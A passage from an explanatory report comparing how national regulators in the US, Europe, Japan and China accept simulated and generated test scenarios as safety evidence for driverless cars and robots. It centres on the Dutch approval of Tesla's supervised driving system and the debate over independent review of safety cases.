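Suppose the authority approves release 14 with the trolley fault still in it. On average, a taxi meets a worker pulling a trolley backwards once every 200,000 hours, and it hits one in five of these workers. Waymo took eight weeks from detecting the first school-bus event to updating its last car. In eight weeks of driving day and night, 100 taxis would meet 0.7 such workers and cause 0.13 collisions on average. A fleet of 3,800 taxis, about the number in Waymo's flood recall, would meet about 26 workers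 and hit five.

Monitoring is therefore a much better answer to Eriksson's criticism when the first fleet is small. The EU regulation allows for a small first fleet, because member states keep the right to regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic. A country could accept the taxi's approval and still allow only 100 of these taxis on its streets in the first year.

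## What national regulators have accepted in practice

"Accepting" generated tests can mean that a country's rules permit them, that its authority has reviewed them, or that the authority is publicly known to have based an approval on them. Suppose the rules allow simulation and the authority inspects the log of 20,000 simulated parked-van runs, but approves the taxi because of the forty track runs. The country has permitted and reviewed the simulated evidence without relying on it. If the authority publishes only its decision, the next applicant can't tell whether to spend money on a better simulator or on more track time.

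It is easy to check whether a regulator permits generated scenarios as evidence, because the rules are public, but much harder to establish whether the regulator has reviewed or relied on them, because most of the records that would show this are confidential.

### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, without government approval before sale, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. The standards mostly concern equipment. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed adapting its brake standard to cars that no human will ever drive. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that such cars would still have to stop within the same distances. But NHTSA called whether the brakes come on when they should "an independent question relating to Automated Driving System (ADS) performance". A driverless taxi could therefore meet the standard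 even if its software never braked for a pedestrian.

In the United States, a company can rely on generated tests without federal permission or a federal review before launch. NHTSA may look at the tests after something goes wrong. In May 2026, for example, it opened an investigation into the developer Avride after crashes in Texas, using video footage and the company's incident reports.

An exemption from federal safety standards is the closest thing to federal pre-approval. A company needs one to charge for rides in a car without manual controls, and to grant it, NHTSA generally has to find that the car is at least as safe as one that meets the standards. A company could use simulation to support that finding, but an exemption alone would not show how much weight NHTSA gave the simulated results. Zoox applied for an exemption in September 2025 and was still waiting in mid-2026, according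 to Covington.

NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would have examined participants' safety processes, but withdrew the proposal in June 2026. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety groups thought a voluntary programme was too weak.

On July 31, 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on new guidance for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs lists possible chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation with "advanced testing methodologies", which could well cover generated scenarios. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027, and NHTSA may extend it. The guidance will be voluntary. The United States voted for Global Technical Regulation No. 26, but NHTSA would have to make its own rules before any of it became US law.

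Congress could go further. Covington says the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles. The House text from early 2026 would also require manufacturers to have a safety case, which is a smaller step than requiring someone outside the company to review it. Another bill, which a House committee approved in May, would set federal safety requirements for automated trucks and other commercial vehicles.

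California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires separate permits for testing and deployment, and a company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers. Under the DMV's long-standing rules, an applicant for a testing permit must certify that it has tested its cars under controlled conditions that resemble the real ones as closely as practicable. An applicant for a deployment permit must describe its test methods and report its test miles and collisions. These rules do not rule out simulation, but they do not specify how good it must be. In April 2025 the DMV proposed adding a safety case to the requirements.

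California officials have granted a deployment permit to Waymo, which relies heavily on simulation. The permit does not show whether they examined any simulated runs or would have decided differently without them. In October 2023, California's DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The DMV said Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

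### Britain, Germany, Japan and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a system for authorising vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The details depend on a Statement of Safety Principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". In 2025 the government asked for evidence on how to word the statement and measure that standard. In the parked van scenario, the choice of model driver can decide whether the taxi passes, so how the standard is defined and measured will matter more than a general permission to use simulation.

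The government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027. Until authorities start deciding applications under it, the Act is evidence only of what they may accept.

In October 2026 British officials at the UN discussed approving an automated driving system separately from the car it goes into, so that a supplier wouldn't have to repeat the assessment for every model. GlobalAutoRegs lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. If a supplier keeps its scenario generator secret and the carmaker keeps its brake measurements secret, neither can show that the simulator is accurate for the finished car.

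The law firm Pinsent Masons considers Germany arguably the European leader in regulating highly automated driving. In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, approved a Mercedes system that drives in motorway traffic jams while the driver does something else. It did so under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The regulation allows manufacturers to use simulation, especially for situations that are hard to stage, if they show that the results agree with physical tests. The KBA therefore applied a rule that permits virtual evidence, but the approval does not show whether such evidence decided the outcome.

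Japan approved a similar system in the Honda Legend in November 2020. Honda later said it had simulated about 10 million possible situations and driven test cars about 1.3 million km on expressways. Public information about the virtual evidence behind an approved car is rarely this specific, but it comes from the manufacturer. The 10 million figure does not show how varied the situations were, how many the car failed, or how the transport ministry judged them.

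China's pilot programme for automated cars, announced in November 2023, requires simulation as well as track and road tests. In December 2025 the industry ministry admitted two models, made by Changan and Arcfox, for limited use on fast roads in Chongqing and Beijing. Generated scenarios can help a manufacturer meet the simulation requirement, but admission doesn't show how much they contributed. China has also been preparing a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems, which would apply to manufacturers outside the pilot.

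National regulators may soon learn more from one another's decisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN workshop on applying Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 first met on October 15, 2026, to exchange best practices and interpretations. Canada, France and Japan co-chair it. Anonymised examples of simulated evidence that authorities accepted or rejected would help applicants more than another general statement that simulation is allowed.

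### The Dutch approval of Tesla's driver assistance

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla has since renamed Tesla Assisted Driving. The system is driver assistance, not an ADS. RDW says drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but they must watch the road and be able to take over immediately, and they remain responsible for the car. The rules for driverless vehicles therefore don't apply, and the approval sets no precedent for a driverless taxi. It does show that the public may learn little about the evidence behind an approval.

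RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption procedure for new technology. Tesla needed exemptions from the driver-assistance rules because, among other things, its system starts manoeuvres by itself and sometimes exceeds the speed limit to match other traffic. Applicants have to show that their technology is at least as safe as the rules require.

After questions in parliament, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* gave some information about the assessment in June.

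| Subject | What RDW has said | What an outside assessor would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Physical tests | More than 1,000 runs and 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads | The number of runs in each condition, the pass criteria and the failures |
| Driving data | 1.8 million km in Europe with the system, compared with recent Teslas without it | The rates for both groups, and how similar their roads and drivers were |
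| Conclusion | At least as safe as other driver assistance systems | The measure of safety and its uncertainty |
| Use since approval | About 24 million km in the Netherlands without "relevant incidents" | The definition of a relevant incident |

RDW doesn't mention simulation or generated scenarios in this account. The confidential file may still include them, so we can't infer from the approval whether RDW accepts or requires them.

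RDW's last figure is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Even if "relevant incidents" includes every death, 24 million km (about 15 million miles) without one only gives an upper bound, by the 3/n rule, of about 20 deaths per 100 million miles, or 18 times the human rate in the RAND calculation.

Tesla has published much more than RDW. *Article 39*, Tesla's online collection of its evidence, reports over 230,000 "scenario tests" with no safety-critical events. The tests come from driving fixed routes in six European cities, not from generated scenarios. Tesla counted a test each time the car met a listed feature, such as a traffic light or a crosswalk. The car passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, so it failed roughly 75. Driving through the same junctions repeatedly is also weaker evidence than driving through a different junction each time.

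Tesla also reports 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by the system's performance. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3.8 such collisions per million miles. Human drivers had 3.0 crashes per million miles in the Michigan records, so Tesla's result can't rule out a rate somewhat worse than theirs. The comparison is rough because the two figures count different kinds of crash. Trained drivers were also supervising the cars. If one of them braked for a pedestrian the software had missed, those miles would still count as collision-free.

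Tesla acknowledges that its comparisons across its customers' cars do not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch Full Self-Driving on when driving is easy. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined Tesla's studies for a Reuters investigation, published in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). They said the European sample was too small to compare crash rates meaningfully. Tesla had instead counted events such as hard braking and honking, some of which the researchers considered poor indicators of danger.

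Newer figures cover the first months of customer use in five European countries. Tesla counted 12 collisions with the system on and 627 in manually driven cars, according to Reuters. To compare them, an assessor needs the number of collisions per kilometre in each mode on the same kinds of road. The assessor also needs to know how Tesla classifies a crash when the driver takes over a second before impact.

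### What stayed secret

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), an advocacy group, sent RDW nine questions a few days after the approval (*Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised*, 2026). It asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond the automatic emergency braking that EU law already requires. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, and how RDW had dealt with a US investigation into cameras degraded by conditions such as glare. The question about glare concerns the same low-sun problem as the parked-van example, but in a system already on sale.

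In its June explanation, RDW mentioned busy cities, extreme weather, European driving data and monthly safety reports from Tesla instead of the usual annual ones, but not night driving or glare. It also weakened its conclusion about the system, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June. The June claim needs less evidence, but RDW published no results to support either claim.

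Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW refused to release its test documents or explain how it had evaluated safety, citing its duty to protect manufacturers' information. Emails showed Tesla had pressed for secrecy since late 2024. In one, a Tesla employee wanted confirmation that RDW would "never" release a particular document. RDW told Reuters that it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and had not withheld anything at Tesla's request. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped write European rules on automated driving, saw no reason why the test details couldn't be public.

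*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) also reports that Tesla argued its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to watch the tests, and that RDW offered to monitor some of them remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about over-the-air software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority didn't want to "dive too deep in technical details". The reply is worrying because an update can introduce a fault that earlier tests could not have found, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows.

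RDW says that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of an assessment and doesn't compromise its independence. It also says that its own data experts checked Tesla's statistics and that it did not rely only on information from the company. Norway's road authority, which has seen the Dutch data, gives this some support by saying that the data differ from the more flattering figures on Tesla's website. Secrecy prevents outsiders, including people who share the road with these cars, from finding out whether the review was poor, though it isn't evidence that it was.

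For each test condition, RDW could have published the number of runs, the rule for passing and the number of failures without revealing how Tesla's software works. It could have kept the exact positions and timings confidential, which would also have made it harder for manufacturers to tune their software to the tests.

The Dutch infrastructure minister declined to pause or reopen the approval of Tesla's system (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). Seven other EU countries had allowed the system by October, and regulators elsewhere were relying heavily on the Dutch assessment. In a letter to ministers, *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), ETSC urged them to wait until someone other than the manufacturer had publicly answered the letter's questions. It also pointed out that Europe has no independent body to investigate these systems in use, as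 the NTSB does in the United States.

In November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the maximum by which the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, this lowers the system's maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. With half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², the stopping distance from that speed falls from 41 m to 24 m. The parked-van tests go no faster than 50 km/h, so they would not have shown any effect of the old setting.

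EU-wide approval requires the votes of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the meeting expected to consider approval had moved to December 15. According to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026), the European Commission wants further safety-related changes first.

### Who should review a safety case

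On February 23, 2026, NHTSA received comments on the draft GTR from Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents the car industry. Both support safety cases, but they disagree on independent review, specifically who should check the cases and when.

Consumer Reports warns that, without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations", in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough for public roads. NHTSA could do the assessment itself or require outside experts to verify and validate the system. Consumer Reports also wants companies to report how far their vehicles drive with the automated driving system engaged, because crash counts mean little without that distance.

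The Alliance opposes any mandatory review before launch. It argues that this would be European-style type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical infrastructure to run. It adds that no country can yet assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for, and that long reviews would delay technology that could save lives. It would prefer NHTSA to audit companies' documents and focus on problems that appear after deployment.

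If a law did require independent review, the Alliance would want it to allow reviewers from inside the company, as long as they were organisationally separate from the developers. It says outside reviewers may be scarce and could expose trade secrets. It also asks who would be liable if a reviewer approved a safety case and a fault emerged later.

The argument about legal authority gives Congress a reason to act if it wants such reviews, but it doesn't show that they are useless. The shortage of expertise is a stronger objection, though the Dutch case suggests the cost is manageable. RDW charged Tesla €365,000 for five months' work. At the same rate, the 18-month assessment would have cost about €1.3 million, or €33 for each of the nearly 40,000 cars using the system in the Netherlands by June. A small developer would find the bill much harder to pay, and a driverless system would probably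 need a longer review.

A reviewer inside the taxi company can run the simulator, question the engineers and notice that every generated pedestrian walks forwards. An outside reviewer with only a written report might miss that. But the internal reviewer also works for the executives who want to launch. A useful outside reviewer therefore needs the same access, including the right to choose new scenarios and plant faults in the software.

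Waiting until after launch is riskier with a larger fleet. In the example of the 3,800 taxis and the delivery workers with trolleys, a reviewer who asked about people walking backwards might have prevented all five collisions.

The Alliance also worries that lawyers could use safety documents against manufacturers in court. This is a serious problem for generated testing, because a company has a reason to search less thoroughly if the failures it finds could be used against it. Lawmakers could protect internal hazard logs while still requiring companies to publish the total number of failures, the test conditions and the reviewer's conclusions.

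In October 2026, the Netherlands presented a UN working group with a plan to rely more on company processes, through an "AI management system" covering data, testing and changes to models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the plan would avoid both test procedures written for specific AI products and repeat approval of updated models. This would suit software that changes every few weeks. But an audit of the process can't show that a particular release brakes for a pedestrian, so somebody would still have to test each important update.

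### Robots

For most robots sold in the EU, the manufacturer declares that its product complies with the law, so authorities usually make no approval decision that could show whether they accept generated scenarios. This will remain true when the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, starts to apply in January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the risks and keep a technical file. If a robot's safety depends on sensor data, the file should describe, where appropriate, the system's limits and how the company developed, tested and validated it. Generated tests could form part of that description, but the regulation does not specifically require them.

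Some machines do need an outside assessment by an organisation called a notified body. They include machines in which "self-evolving" systems based on machine learning perform safety functions, though it is unclear whether this covers a model that stops learning before the machine is sold. The answer could matter for a warehouse version of the robot in the York experiment, which might need a notified body if its learned controller were the only thing preventing collisions with people. If a conventional laser scanner stopped the robot whenever someone came close, the learned controller would probably not be performing a safety function. Generated obstacle courses would then mainly show how well the robot did its job, and the safety argument would depend on the scanner.

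ISO 10218:2025, the two-part standard for industrial robots, relies on more traditional evidence, which manufacturers gather by methods such as inspection, measurement, practical tests and design reviews. It covers the robot itself and the complete installation, but not household robots. Where a robot may touch people, the standard limits the force and pressure of the contact. A simulation can help engineers find the movements likely to press hardest on a worker's hand, but they still need to measure the force on the real machine.

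Driverless trucks in warehouses have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. Its tests for detecting people use cylinders, including an upright one 70 mm wide and 400 mm tall that represents a leg. A truck could detect the cylinder reliably in an empty aisle and still miss a worker who steps out from behind a pallet. A developer could use generated layouts to find the places where shelves and pallets hide people longest, then repeat the physical test there.
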